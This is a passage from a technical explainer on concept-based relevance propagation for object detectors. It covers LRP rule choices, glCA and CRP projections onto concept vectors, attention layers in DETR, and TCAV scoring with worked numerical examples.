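For the same network and image, the wheel neuron has 108 per cent of the total under the basic rule and 58 per cent under z-plus. A statement such as "wheels account for 58 per cent of the evidence" therefore needs to include the rule, and percentages from studies that used different rules can't be compared.

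If P and Q pass through a ReLU, setting the wheel neuron to zero makes P zero and Q 3, and the score falls from 6 to 1.5. This drop of 4.5 differs from all the relevance values above and lies between the wheel's relevance under the basic rule and its relevance under z-plus.

The z-plus rule also hides evidence against a class. Setting the wing neuron to zero would raise the score by 4, but the neuron's relevance under this rule is zero. If every layer uses z-plus and the starting relevance is positive, no neuron can receive negative relevance. Finding out whether a concept lowers a class score therefore requires the epsilon or gamma rule in at least some layers.

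### Merging batch normalisation

Many detectors follow each convolution with *batch normalisation*, which rescales a channel. It subtracts a mean m, divides by a standard deviation s, multiplies by a learned scale g and adds a learned shift h. All four numbers are fixed once training ends. If the convolution computes w · x + b, the two layers together are therefore equivalent to a single convolution with

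weights g · w / s and bias g · (b − m) / s + h.

Replacing the pair with this single layer leaves the detector's output unchanged but can change the explanation. Suppose two inputs contribute 2 and −12, so the convolution outputs −10. With a mean of −12, a standard deviation of 0.5, a scale of 1 and no shift, normalisation turns this into 4. As a separate layer, the normalisation scales the −10 to −20 and adds a constant of 24. The z-plus rule discards the −20 because it is negative, so no relevance passes back to the convolution. In the merged layer, the inputs contribute 4 and −24, and the rule passes the relevance to the first input.

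Dreyer and colleagues merged batch normalisation layers with neighbouring convolutions in all four of their networks, citing earlier evidence that this improves explanations considerably. They applied the epsilon rule to some batch normalisation layers in YOLOv6 that have no convolution next to them. They also inserted a module that sums the branches wherever several branches of a network meet, so that a rule can divide the relevance among them.

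### The rules used for SSD and Faster R-CNN

Motzkus and colleagues found no established way to apply LRP to detectors, so they followed the usual practice for classifiers. They merged batch normalisation into neighbouring layers, used the epsilon rule in the deep layers near the output, and used the alpha-1-beta-0 rule for the convolutions in the backbone. The backbone is the part taken from a classifier (VGG in their SSD and ResNet in their Faster R-CNN).

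This combination keeps some of the counterevidence because the epsilon rule can produce negative relevance in the deep layers. That relevance stays negative when it reaches the backbone, but the backbone's own negative contributions no longer count.

For L-CRP, Dreyer and colleagues generally made their heatmaps with the z-plus rule in all convolutions except the first, where they used the *flat rule*, which divides relevance equally among a neuron's inputs and gives a smoother heatmap. They found that the epsilon rule can be noisy in some deep layers, so the rules used for classifiers may not always give stable concept scores. Removal tests can determine which rule best matches a detector's behaviour.

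### Where relevance starts

Relevance propagation in a classifier usually starts from the score of the predicted class, but in a detector the tester must first decide which boxes and classes to explain.

L-CRP starts from one box k and one class y. Its starting relevance for any box b and class c is

R(b, c) = the class score, if b = k and c = y; otherwise 0.

Tracing relevance back from one object's score at a time gives a separate explanation for each detected object. If two cars stand side by side, the explanation for the left car leaves out the right car unless the network used the right car as evidence.

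glCA offers three options. Karasmanoglou and colleagues had applied LRP to YOLOv5 in 2022 by starting from all objects of one class together, and Motzkus and colleagues extended this idea.

| Starting point in glCA | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The whole output, clipped to positive values and scaled to between 0 and 1 | Does the detector use wheels anywhere in processing this image? |
| A selection of objects or classes | Does it use wheels for the cars in this image? |
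| A single detection | Does it use wheels for this car? |

The whole-output option skips non-maximum suppression. Clipping keeps negative outputs from propagating relevance backward that would cancel the positive evidence for the concept. For the other two options, the tester starts from the filtered detections and sets everything outside the selection to zero.

The rules divide relevance in the same proportions regardless of the amount. Doubling the starting value therefore doubles every relevance, and starting from two boxes gives the sum of their separate explanations. For a single detection, the starting value affects only the scale, but when several detections are explained together, it determines how much weight each object gets.

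The whole-output option is hard to interpret for a particular class. If fifteen raw boxes cover one large car and only one covers a small car, the large car may dominate the result. Wheels that support "bicycle" also count, not just those that support "car". A tester studying how "wheel" relates to "car" should start from single car detections or a selection that contains only cars.

### What the class score leaves out

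An explanation that starts from the class score omits any evidence that affects only the box coordinates, which the detector computes with separate output neurons. For example, the lower edge of a wheel might determine where the bottom of the box goes without making "car" any more likely. The concept "wheel" would then have little relevance even though the box would be wrong without it.

A detection's coordinates can also determine whether it survives non-maximum suppression. *PhaseWin* (2026), a study of heatmaps, says detectors are harder to explain than classifiers because category, location, confidence and filtering are coupled in this way.

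LRP could start from a box coordinate instead of a class score, but the result would be harder to interpret, because a left edge at pixel 120 is a distance from the side of the image, not an amount of evidence like a class score of 6. ODAM, a gradient-based method for explaining detectors, produces heatmaps for both the class and the coordinates, and can merge them by taking the highest value at each point. Cui and Fan object that a merged map no longer explains any particular output. They also show that DETR produces boxes and class scores even for a completely black image, so they recommend measuring contributions relative to those outputs instead of zero.

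SSD's offsets are easier to interpret because an offset of zero leaves the default box unchanged. Relevance traced from an offset would show what moved or stretched the box. Motzkus and colleagues deliberately explained only the class, not the location.

If a detector computes an objectness score, relevance traced back from that score shows what made the detector respond to an object of any kind. In YOLOv5, the final confidence is the objectness score multiplied by the class score, so scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. If wheels raised the objectness score but not the class score for "car", they would still raise the final confidence for "car", and an explanation of the class score alone would miss this.

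### Examining a missed object

If the detector misses a car, the explanation can start from a raw box. Mikriukov and colleagues have the tester specify the box that the detector should have found, then pick the raw box that overlaps it most.

Suppose the desired box is 100 pixels wide and 60 high, and a raw box of the same size lies 20 pixels to the right. They share 80 × 60 = 4,800 pixels and together cover 7,200, so their overlap is 4,800 / 7,200 = 0.67. If no other raw box overlaps the desired box more, the tester uses this one, however low its score. Mikriukov and colleagues traced gradients from the chosen box, and LRP can also start from that box.

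It helps to check first why the box disappeared. If its score was too low, the explanation may show which evidence was weak or counted against "car". If the score was high but non-maximum suppression removed the box because of a neighbouring one, the class score doesn't explain the miss, and the tester should look at that neighbour.

The choice of rule also matters here because the score can be negative before the detector squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose wheels contribute 1 to the score for a car and darkness contributes −3, for a total of −2. The basic rule returns these two contributions unchanged. The z-plus rule assigns the whole −2 to wheels, the only positive contribution, so the only evidence for the car appears to count against it. The version of the gamma rule that follows the sign of the score avoids this mistake.

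### Detectors with attention layers

Detectors in the DETR family need additional rules. In the original DETR, a convolutional network turns the image into a grid of features, which a transformer processes further. A fixed set of *object queries* then collects information from these features, and each query produces one candidate box with its class scores. The tester can easily choose a starting point by picking one query and one class, but tracing the relevance back through the transformer is difficult.

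Its *attention layers* compute three vectors for each element, called the query, key and value. Each layer compares each query with the keys, and the softmax function turns the results into attention weights A that add up to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the values, A · V. The weights in a convolution are fixed after training, but A and V both depend on the image, and the basic rule has no way to divide relevance between two such factors.

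A simple solution is to treat the attention weights as constants and pass all the relevance to the values. In *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026) did something similar for a segmentation network in which one branch scales the signal from another. They gave all the relevance to the signal and none to the scaling branch. They also applied LRP to a YOLOv6 model that finds cars in drone images of floods, so the method is still in use for convolutional detectors.

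When attention weights are held constant, the explanation covers the information the network gathered from the places it attended to, but not why it attended there. For example, if wheels direct an object query to a car, but the query then gathers mainly information about the bodywork, the concept "wheel" gets too little relevance.

*AttnLRP* divides the relevance equally between the two factors. If a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 and the product has a relevance of 2, each factor receives 1. The relevance of the attention weights then has to pass through softmax. For an input x_i with output s_i and output relevance R_i, the rule is

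relevance of x_i = x_i · (R_i − s_i · Σ_j R_j).

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the same formula by multiplying gradients by inputs. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes the *AttnLRP* rules as conserving relevance locally, but this holds for softmax only if the relevance not assigned to the inputs is counted as bias. For example, with inputs of 1 and 0 and a relevance of 1 on the first output, the formula assigns the inputs relevances of 0.27 and 0, which leaves 0.73 to be counted as bias.

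Transformers also use *layer normalisation*, which calculates a new mean and standard deviation for each input, so the tester can't merge it into the neighbouring weights the way batch normalisation can be merged. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and layer normalisation as the main causes of unreliable explanations in these networks. LRP users often pass relevance through layer normalisation unchanged. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) did this in a vision transformer that recognises individual animals, and found that treating attention weights as constants conserved relevance much better than using the full set of rules.

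Transformers also add a code for each location to the features, and *AttnLRP* normally gives these codes no relevance. When *Revisiting LRP* (2025) assigned relevance to them in image classifiers, the relevance spread over whole objects instead of a few patches. This could matter more in a detector, which has to locate objects as well as name them.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have traced relevance with LRP through an entire DETR-type detector. The closest attempts are two partial versions that Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) used as baselines for their own method in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. They turned each explanation of a DETR detection into an object mask and compared the masks with the labelled object outlines in 5,000 COCO images. The partial versions reached an average precision of 4.7 and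 7.2, compared with 13.1 for theirs, which combines attention weights with gradients. This test rewards heatmaps that cover the object, so it does not show which method better reflects what DETR uses.

Programming has been part of the obstacle. Chefer and colleagues observed that LRP requires custom code for every layer, and the software for *AttnLRP* supports language models and vision transformers, but not DETR. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, reduced this work by writing rules for 47 basic operations instead of whole layers. Their software covered 99.92 per cent of the operations in 15 networks, none of which was a detector.

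Later DETR models add a sampling step. In Deformable DETR, the layer computes a few locations from each object query and samples the features there. Treating the locations and attention weights as constants would make the layer a weighted sum, so the ordinary rules would apply, but the explanation would leave out why the network sampled those points.

*EIVE* (2026) avoids these problems by using the attention weights directly to show where each object query gets information. But these weights apply to locations, not channels, so they can't show how much of a class score lies along a concept vector.

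## How relevance is restricted to one concept

glCA combines LRP with a concept vector to estimate how much of a car's class score comes from wheels. There is more than one way to combine them, and the choice matters: in the worked example below, the same concept receives 54, 68 or 76 per cent of the relevance, depending on the formula.

### The procedure in glCA

Motzkus and colleagues restrict an explanation to one concept in four steps:

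1. Choose a layer and learn the concept vector v for "wheel" from labelled images, as a classifier CAV, a pattern CAV or a Net2Vec vector.
2. Choose a detection and run LRP from its class score back to that layer, which gives the relevances R.
3. Project R onto v.
4. Continue LRP from the layer to the pixels, starting from the projected relevance instead of R.

They write the third step as

R_CAV = R · v.

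The concept vectors have one weight per channel, so the restriction works the same way in every cell. One example uses the vector for "eye" to explain a detection of "cat". In another, the ordinary LRP heatmap covers a whole vehicle, while the glCA heatmap concentrates on the wheels. Red pixels support the class through the concept, and blue pixels count against it.

Only the third step is new. Other methods that pass a score backwards could replace LRP in the second and fourth steps. Motzkus and colleagues used only concepts that a classifier could recognise from the activations with more than 85 per cent accuracy, which excludes concepts that the layer barely encodes. Whether the detector uses the remaining concepts depends on the relevance that arrives in the second step.

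*VITAL* (2025), a method for visualising what image classifiers have learned, combines a concept direction with LRP differently. It finds the cell where the activations are most similar to the direction, uses the direction as the starting relevance there, and runs LRP down to the pixels. This shows which pixels make up the concept. But the calculation doesn't use a class score, so it can't show whether "car" depends on wheels.

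### Selecting channels instead

*Concept Relevance Propagation* (CRP), which Achtibat and colleagues introduced for classifiers, has no concept vector. L-CRP is its version for detectors and segmentation networks. At the chosen layer, CRP keeps the relevance of one or more channels and sets the rest to zero:

R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) · δ_j · R_j,

where δ_j is 1 if neuron j belongs to a chosen channel and 0 otherwise. Below that layer, LRP continues as usual.

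Starting from a single class is the same kind of condition, since it sets the other outputs to zero. A tester can therefore combine "dog" at the output with a channel for "fur" in an earlier layer. Choosing two channels in the same layer keeps relevance that passes through either one, while choosing them in different layers keeps only relevance that passes through both.

Achtibat and colleagues use a photograph of a dog to show why this is useful. In the ordinary heatmap, the area around the eye dominates. Separate heatmaps show that the relevance of the "eye" and "snout" channels is concentrated on this small area, while the relevance of "fur" is spread over the body. In total, "fur" contributes more to the score than "eye". These totals are meaningful because, after the selection, CRP loses only the relevance that biases and stabilising terms absorb, and the contributions of all the channels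 add up to the layer's total.

People have to name the channels themselves when they use CRP. For each one, the software collects the images in which the channel was most relevant to a class and crops them to the relevant part. Achtibat and colleagues named a channel in the classifier VGG-16 "fur" after looking at 12 such crops. They acknowledge that such names depend on their subjective understanding of the examples. A name can also be too narrow. Heydari and colleagues named a channel in their YOLOv6 car detector "white vehicle side windows", but it was also the most relevant channel when the detector mistook a window on a roof for a white car.

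*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) keeps CRP's relevance scores but represents each neuron's meaning as a vector. Software can then compare neurons without needing names for them, for example to find a neuron's closest counterpart in another network.

In glCA, the tester starts by naming a concept, such as wheels, and supplying labelled examples of it. This avoids searching through hundreds of channels, but glCA tests only concepts the tester has thought of, whereas CRP can reveal unexpected ones.

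Motzkus and colleagues describe CRP as a special case of glCA in which v has a weight of 1 for one channel and 0 for the others. Dreyer and colleagues remark that L-CRP could in principle be extended "trivially" to directions. The calculation is simple, but using a direction requires choosing a formula. The formulas below all return the channel's relevance when v selects a single channel, but they give different results when v mixes channels.

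### Two readings of R · v

Take an invented layer with three channels and look at one cell of its grid. The activations, relevances and concept vector are

a = (2, 1, 0.5), R = (1.2, 0.6, 0.2), v = (0.8, 0, 0.6).

The relevances add up to 2.0, and v has length 1.

If R · v is read as a dot product, it is a single number, 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 1.08. But the fourth step of glCA needs one value per channel, and there are two obvious ways to get these values.

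*Channel-wise weighting* multiplies each channel's relevance by its weight in v. This gives (0.96, 0, 0.12), which adds up to 1.08.

Projecting one vector onto another usually means *orthogonal projection*, which multiplies the dot product by v. This gives 1.08 × (0.8, 0, 0.6) = (0.864, 0, 0.648), whose components sum to about 1.51.

Motzkus and colleagues write that they project the relevance linearly in the direction of the concept vector, which suggests orthogonal projection, but their formula also fits channel-wise weighting. The choice may make little difference to a heatmap, but it changes the share of the evidence attributed to wheels from 54 per cent with channel-wise weighting to 76 per cent with orthogonal projection.

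In orthogonal projection, the concept's total relevance is the dot product times the sum of the weights in v. If the positive and negative weights cancel, as in (0.71, −0.71, 0), the total is zero whatever the detector does. Orthogonal projection can also give relevance to an inactive channel. If the third channel had zero activation and relevance, it would still receive 0.58, and LRP would have to trace this amount back from a neuron that contributed nothing.

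Channel-wise weighting keeps the relevance of inactive channels at zero, but its result depends on how many channels share the concept. Suppose a concept vector has a weight of 0.1 in each of 100 channels, and the layer encodes only this concept, so all 100 channels have equal activations and a relevance of 0.02 each. The concept should receive the total relevance of 2.0, but channel-wise weighting assigns it only 0.2.

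### Decomposition with a virtual layer

Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) derived a different formula for image classifiers in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*. They insert a *virtual layer* that rotates the activations into new coordinates and then back. The network's output doesn't change, but each new coordinate can stand for one concept, and LRP can pass through the virtual layer like any other layer.

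If v is one of the new axes, its coordinate is v · a = 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.9. On the way back to the original coordinates, it contributes 1.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 to the first channel, whose activation is 2, and 1.9 × 0.6 = 1.14 to the third, whose activation is 0.5. The basic LRP rule divides relevance in proportion to these contributions, so the concept receives

1.52 / 2 × 1.2 + 1.14 / 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.912 + 0.456 = 1.368.

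The contribution to the third channel is larger than the channel's activation because another axis contributes −0.64 there.

The general formula is shorter. Let c be the relevance of each channel divided by its activation, with c = 0 for silent channels. Here c = (0.6, 0.6, 0.4). Then

concept relevance = (v · a)(v · c) = 1.9 × 0.72 = 1.368.

The remaining 0.632 belongs to everything in the layer perpendicular to v. The tester can calculate this remainder without choosing the other axes.

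To carry the concept's relevance back to the pixels, LRP first divides the 1.368 among the original channels in proportion to their contributions to v · a, which were 1.6, 0 and 0.3. This gives (1.152, 0, 0.216). Subtracting these values from R leaves (0.048, 0.6, −0.016) as the relevance outside the concept. The two parts add up to R in each channel, and with LRP their pixel maps also add up to the ordinary heatmap.

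Together with v, the axes (0.6, 0, −0.8) and (0, 1, 0) form a complete set of mutually perpendicular concepts, which lets us compare how the formulas handle such a set.

| Formula | v | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | (0, 1, 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel-wise weighting | 1.08 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 2.24 |
| Orthogonal projection | 1.51 | −0.11 | 0.60 | 2.00 |
| Virtual layer | 1.37 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 2.00 |

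Orthogonal projection and the virtual layer both conserve total relevance over a complete set of perpendicular axes, but channel-wise weighting generally does not. The virtual layer conserves it because the relevances sum to a · c, and rotating a and c together leaves their dot product unchanged. The virtual layer also avoids the odd results above. Silent channels stay at zero, and a concept that accounts for all of the activation receives all of the relevance, however many channels share it.

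This conservation applies only within the layer. If a class score of 6 leaves a total relevance of 4.8 at the layer, the parts add up to 4.8, so a concept's share should be calculated as a fraction of the layer's total, not of the class score.

A concept can also occupy several axes of a virtual layer. The formula is then the dot product of the coordinates of a and c along these axes. Chormai and colleagues learned such groups of axes from 500 training images for each class, without concept labels, by searching for directions that carried much relevance. For the class "basketball", four groups separated the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

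### Whether losing relevance matters

Motzkus and colleagues acknowledge that their projection does not conserve relevance, but they consider this reasonable because the projection can be seen as a filter that removes information unrelated to the concept.

Filtering can improve a heatmap even though it discards relevance, as CRP also does when it sets channels to zero. Chormai and colleagues covered square patches of an image in order of relevance and measured the area under the curve of the class score, where a smaller area means the score fell faster. In VGG16, relevance filtered through the single most relevant direction for each class gave an average area of 5.36, compared with 5.97 for unfiltered relevance, 7.67 for the most relevant single channel and 9.28 for a random direction. They suggest that the filter removed counterevidence that had hidden mildly relevant parts of the image.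 The filtering directions came from a search for relevance rather than from labelled concepts, so the result supports filtering along directions in general more than it supports any particular "wheel" vector.

Whether the defence works for glCA depends on how one reads the formula. If a filter has removed everything unrelated to wheels, applying it again should change nothing. Orthogonal projection, the virtual layer and CRP's selection pass this test. Channel-wise weighting fails it, reducing 1.08 to 0.84 on the second pass, because it also shrinks the relevance of channels that belong to the concept. Orthogonal projection, however, wrongly adds relevance, raising the third channel from 0.2 to 0.648 in the worked example.

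The defence is adequate for a heatmap, where a viewer compares pixels with one another and a common factor makes no difference, but it is weaker for numerical claims. Motzkus and colleagues also compare the relevance in the layer with and without the projection to obtain a ratio of concept use. This ratio isn't a share of the evidence if the filter removes some of the concept's own relevance or creates new relevance. Ratios for the same vector may still rank images sensibly, but concluding from them that a detector relies twice as much on wheels as on headlights would be risky.

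### Sensitivity times presence

In the virtual-layer formula, the factor v · a measures how much of the concept is present in the activations, and v · c measures how strongly the class score responds to the concept.

In a network with ReLU activations and the basic LRP rule, c is exactly the gradient of the class score. An active neuron j has a_j = z_j, so R_j / z_j equals c_j. Substituting this into the basic rule gives

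R_i = a_i · Σ_j w_ij · c_j, and therefore c_i = Σ_j w_ij · c_j,

where w_ij is the weight of the connection and the sum runs over the active neurons j. This is how a gradient passes back through a ReLU network. At the output, relevance and score are equal, so c starts at 1, as the gradient does.

The earlier example with wheels, windscreens and aircraft wings confirms this. The activations were 2, 1 and 1, and the relevances under the basic rule were 6.5, 3.5 and −4. Dividing each relevance by its activation gives 3.25, 3.5 and −4. The score is P + 0.5 · Q, and raising the wheel neuron's activation by 1 raises P by 3 and Q by 0.5, so the score rises by 3.25.

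With c as the gradient, v · c is the directional derivative that Kim and colleagues use in TCAV, their method for testing classifiers with concept vectors:

S = limit of [score(a + ε · v) − score(a)] / ε as ε approaches 0.

In the example with three channels, the TCAV sensitivity S is 0.72, so a step of 0.01 along v raises the score by about 0.0072. The concept relevance is therefore S times v · a, the amount of the concept present. Achtibat and colleagues object that TCAV sensitivity measures how the output changes, not how much a concept contributes. Multiplying by v · a addresses this objection.

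For the car with a bicycle leaning against it, suppose v · a is 3 both in a cell that shows a wheel of the car and in one that shows a wheel of the bicycle. If the score for the car's box has a sensitivity of 0.4 to the first cell and 0 to the second, the concept relevances are 1.2 and 0. A measure of presence alone would count both wheels equally. In a third cell that shows empty road, the sensitivity might also be 0.4, because a wheel there would raise the score. If v · a is zero in that cell, its concept relevance is 0, but a measure of sensitivity alone would count it as much as the car's wheel.

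The product also estimates how much removing the concept would lower the score. Subtracting 1.9 · v from the activations removes their component along v. If the rest of the network were linear, the score would fall by 1.9 × 0.72 = 1.368, which is the concept relevance. Real networks are linear only over small changes, and this change is large. It would turn the third activation into 0.5 − 1.14 = −0.64, a value that a ReLU never produces. The estimate can therefore be wrong, and testing it requires removing the concept and measuring the change in the score.

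Concept relevance can be low for two reasons, which the factors v · a and v · c help to distinguish. Motzkus and colleagues found that a vector for "wheel" may represent a medium-sized bicycle wheel seen from the side but miss the small wheels of an office chair or a plane. For a missed wheel, v · a is small, even if the class score would respond to wheels. If v · a is large and v · c is near zero, the vector detects wheels, but the class score for this detection doesn't respond to them.

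The equality with TCAV holds for the basic rule, holds approximately for the epsilon rule, and fails for the z-plus and alpha-1-beta-0 rules. In the earlier example, z-plus gives the wheel neuron a relevance of 3.5, and dividing by its activation gives 1.75 instead of the gradient of 3.25. Motzkus and colleagues used alpha-1-beta-0 in the backbones of SSD and Faster R-CNN, so v · c there is the response under that rule and not the true sensitivity of the score.

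Other attribution methods give a product of the same form with a different c. Chormai and colleagues show this for *integrated gradients*, which averages the gradient while the activations grow from zero to their actual values. This could help where the class score has levelled off, because the local gradient there is close to zero even if the concept did much to raise the score before that point.

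The steps above are algebra and have not been published as a method for detectors. Chormai and colleagues tested virtual layers in image classifiers, and no detector study appears to have used (v · a)(v · c) with labelled concept vectors. Trying the formula would take little extra work because it needs only numbers that glCA already computes.

### Negative values

Concept relevance is negative when the two factors have opposite signs. For example, if an image shows wheels and wheels lower the score for "boat", v · a might be 1.9 and v · c might be −0.3, which gives a concept relevance of −0.57.

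Concept relevance is positive when both of its factors are negative. If v · a is −1 and v · c is −0.5, the concept relevance is 0.5, even though the activations point away from "wheel". One could read this as a lack of wheels supporting "boat". A positive value can therefore mean either that the concept is present and helps, or that its opposite is present and the concept would hurt. Reversing v changes the sign of both factors but not their product, so a tester who wants to show the direction of the effect should also report the factors.

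Concept relevance can be negative even when no channel counts against the class. With the same a and c as before and v = (0.6, −0.8, 0), v · a = 0.4 and v · c = −0.12, so the concept relevance is −0.048, although all three channels have positive relevance. A step along v raises the first channel and lowers the second, and the loss outweighs the gain. Concept relevance can therefore be negative even when every layer uses the z-plus rule. Chormai and colleagues prove that it can't be negative if c is a positive multiple of a, because the product is then (v · a)² times a positive number.

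Channel-wise weighting produces negative values more easily, because each channel with a negative weight in v turns supporting evidence into evidence against the class, regardless of the other weights. Blue pixels in a glCA heatmap may come from this sign change or from real counterevidence, and the colour alone doesn't show which.

The factor v · a measures the distance from the point where all activations are zero, not from a typical image without wheels. The classifier behind a CAV corrects for this with its offset b, but the product leaves b out, so a positive v · a does not prove that the image shows a wheel.

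### Overlapping concepts

Relevance is conserved across perpendicular axes, but the vectors for labelled concepts are rarely perpendicular. Kim and colleagues expected this for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair. The vectors for wheels and roads also overlap, because wheels and roads appear together.

Suppose the vector for "road" is u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.48 with the "wheel" vector. Its concept relevance is (u · a)(u · c) = 2.0 × 0.84 = 1.68. Together, wheels and road would account for 1.37 + 1.68 = 3.05, or 152 per cent of the relevance in the layer. Each number is valid on its own, but adding them counts the overlap twice.

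For the shares to add up, one has to decide how to assign the overlap between concepts. One option is to assign it all to the first concept and use only the part of the second vector that is perpendicular to the first, but the result then depends on the order of the concepts. Another option is to treat the concepts jointly, as Chormai and colleagues did when they adapted the virtual layer to non-perpendicular vectors from an earlier method. They used each concept vector to measure presence, but measured the response along a second vector, calculated from all the concept vectors using a *pseudo-inverse*, a generalised form of matrix inversion. This second vector is perpendicular to all the other concept vectors.

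| Treatment of the overlap | Wheel | Road | Rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each concept on its own | 1.37 | 1.68 | not defined | 3.05 |
| Wheel first | 1.37 | 0.70 | −0.07 | 2.00 |
| Road first | 0.39 | 1.68 | −0.07 | 2.00 |
| Jointly | 0.78 | 1.28 | −0.07 | 2.00 |

The relevance of "wheel" ranges from about 0.39 to 1.37, even though the detector, the image and the vector stay the same. When concept shares are made to add up, each share therefore depends on which other concepts the tester included. The joint solution treats the concepts equally, but it becomes unstable if two vectors are nearly parallel, and it no longer guarantees non-negative values.

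A tester interested in one concept can avoid this decision by using only that concept's separate value. But if the "wheel" vector partly encodes road, as in the examples of entanglement that Nicolson and colleagues constructed, some of the 1.37 may still come from the road.

### Separate vectors for reading and writing

The product (v · a)(v · c) uses the vector v in two ways. In v · a, it is used to measure how much of the concept is present in the activations. In v · c, it represents how the concept changes the activations, and the product gives the effect of that change on the score. The best vector for measuring the concept is not always the best for representing how it changes the activations.

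In the earlier example with glare, the classifier CAV was (1, −1) and the pattern CAV was (1, 0). Suppose again that the class score is the sum of the two channels, so c = (1, 1) and a wheel raises the score by 1. A good measure should give 1 for images with a wheel and 0 for the others.

| Image | Activations | Pattern for both | Classifier for both | Classifier reads, pattern writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
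| Wheel, strong glare | (4, 3) | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| No wheel, strong glare | (3, 3) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel, weak glare | (2, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| No wheel, weak glare | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The pattern CAV finds the right response to a wheel, but it mistakes glare for wheels when it reads the activations. The classifier CAV reads them correctly, but a step along it leaves the score unchanged, so it gives zero everywhere. Only the combination gives the right answer in all four cases:

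concept relevance = (w · a)(s · c),

where w is the classifier vector, s is the pattern vector, and their lengths are such that w · s = 1.

Treating overlapping concepts jointly gives the same pair. If the reading vectors are (1, −1) for wheels and (0, 1) for glare, the pseudo-inverse gives the writing vectors (1, 0) for wheels, which is the pattern CAV, and (1, 1) for glare. For the first image in the table, wheels receive a relevance of 1 and glare receives 6, which add up to the class score of 7. In real data, the pseudo-inverse finds the pattern only if the tester has included the disturbing factors as concepts. The pattern CAV doesn't need a list of these factors because it is computed directly from the labelled images.

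Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, built a method for image classifiers on this division. They call the reading vector the decoding direction and the writing vector the encoding direction. The decoding direction shows where in an image a concept occurs, and the encoding direction shows how varying the concept changes the prediction. Their *concept contribution maps* multiply two factors. The first relates the concept to a class, using the encoding direction and the classifier's weights for that class, and is the same for every image. The second is the amount of the concept in each part of the image, measured with the decoding direction.

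The encoding and decoding directions are learned together without concept labels, then named by comparing them with labelled regions. The encoding direction is based on the covariance formula behind the pattern CAV, with the human label replaced by the value extracted using the decoding direction. Pahde and colleagues had already argued that sensitivity tests need the pattern rather than the classifier's weights.

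A detector needs a different second factor because its response to a concept can vary between boxes and between cells. LRP supplies this response as c. Motzkus and colleagues computed both classifier and pattern CAVs for SSD and Faster R-CNN, but compared them as alternatives, using one vector at a time in the formula R · v. Both vectors come from the same labelled images, so a tester could use them as a pair without collecting more data.

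## From single detections to a score for a whole class

The calculations so far give one value per concept for one detection, such as the part of a car's class score that lies along the "wheel" vector. To make a statement about the class "car", a tester has to repeat the calculation for many cars and combine the results. glCA does not include this step, and Motzkus and colleagues report a ratio of concept use only for each image. The rules for building a table of concepts by classes come mostly from research on image classifiers.

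### The TCAV score

The best-known rule only counts signs. Kim and colleagues define the *TCAV score* as the fraction of a class's images for which a small step along the concept vector raises the class score:

TCAV score = (number of images of the class with S > 0) / (number of images of the class),

where S is the directional derivative. A classifier gives one S per image and class. In a detector, Mikriukov and colleagues calculate S separately for each box, starting from that box's own class score, so the TCAV score becomes a fraction of boxes.

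Suppose the sensitivities of five car detections to "wheel" are 0.9, 0.6, 0.02, 0.01 and −0.3. Four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. A TCAV score near 1 means the concept raises the class score for almost every detection, and one near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. A TCAV score near 0 usually means the concept lowers the class score. But a sensitivity of exactly zero counts as not positive, so a concept that never affects the class score also gets a 0.

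### Testing against random vectors

A vector computed from two sets of random photographs can also get a high TCAV score. This problem is most extreme in a layer whose activations feed directly into the class score as a weighted sum. The gradient there is the same for every detection, so S has the same sign for all of them, and practically any vector scores either 0 or 1. A single score of 1 in such a layer is therefore no evidence that the concept matters.

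Over many random vectors, scores of 0 and 1 balance out to an average of 0.5, because swapping the two sets of photographs reverses the vector and turns a score of 1 into 0. To test for significance, Kim and colleagues train the concept vector many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random images, and calculate a TCAV score for each run. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. They also halve the significance threshold, for example from 0.05 to 0.025, to allow for multiple testing. In one layer of the classifier GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for "zebra" but failed the test. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important concept.

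Nicolson and colleagues describe a version that compares the concept vectors' scores with those of random vectors. Unlike the fixed value of 0.5, this comparison shows how widely random scores spread in the layer.

A concept can pass the test with a tiny effect. If the scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 500 runs has a standard error of 0.0045, so an average score of 0.52 would pass easily. Running many tests also requires a stricter threshold. With 20 concepts and 10 classes there are 200 tests, and at a threshold of 0.025 about five would pass even if no concept had any effect. The test also can't reveal that a "wheel" vector partly represents streets, because every run uses the same concept images.

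### Sensitivities near zero

The TCAV score does not depend on the size of the sensitivities. In the example with five cars, 0.9 and 0.01 count equally, and a slightly different vector could turn the 0.01 into −0.01 and lower the score from 0.8 to 0.6.

Wenkmann and Garreau found that this instability often persists even with many random images, because sensitivities at or near zero keep changing sign. They therefore advise splitting the random images among many runs and averaging the scores, which reduces the variance in proportion to the number of runs.

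*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) disputes this advice because splitting the images makes each vector noisier. If a detection's mean sensitivity is two standard deviations above zero when each vector uses all the images, the sensitivity is positive for 97.7 per cent of vectors. With a quarter of the images per vector, the standard deviation doubles, and the sensitivity is positive for only 84.1 per cent. Averaging the runs gives a steadier score, but one closer to 0.5, although the detector and the concept haven't changed.

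Their alternative, α-TCAV, uses all the images for one vector and replaces the yes-or-no vote with a gradual one. It divides the sensitivity S of each input by τ, its standard deviation over repeated draws of the vector, and averages

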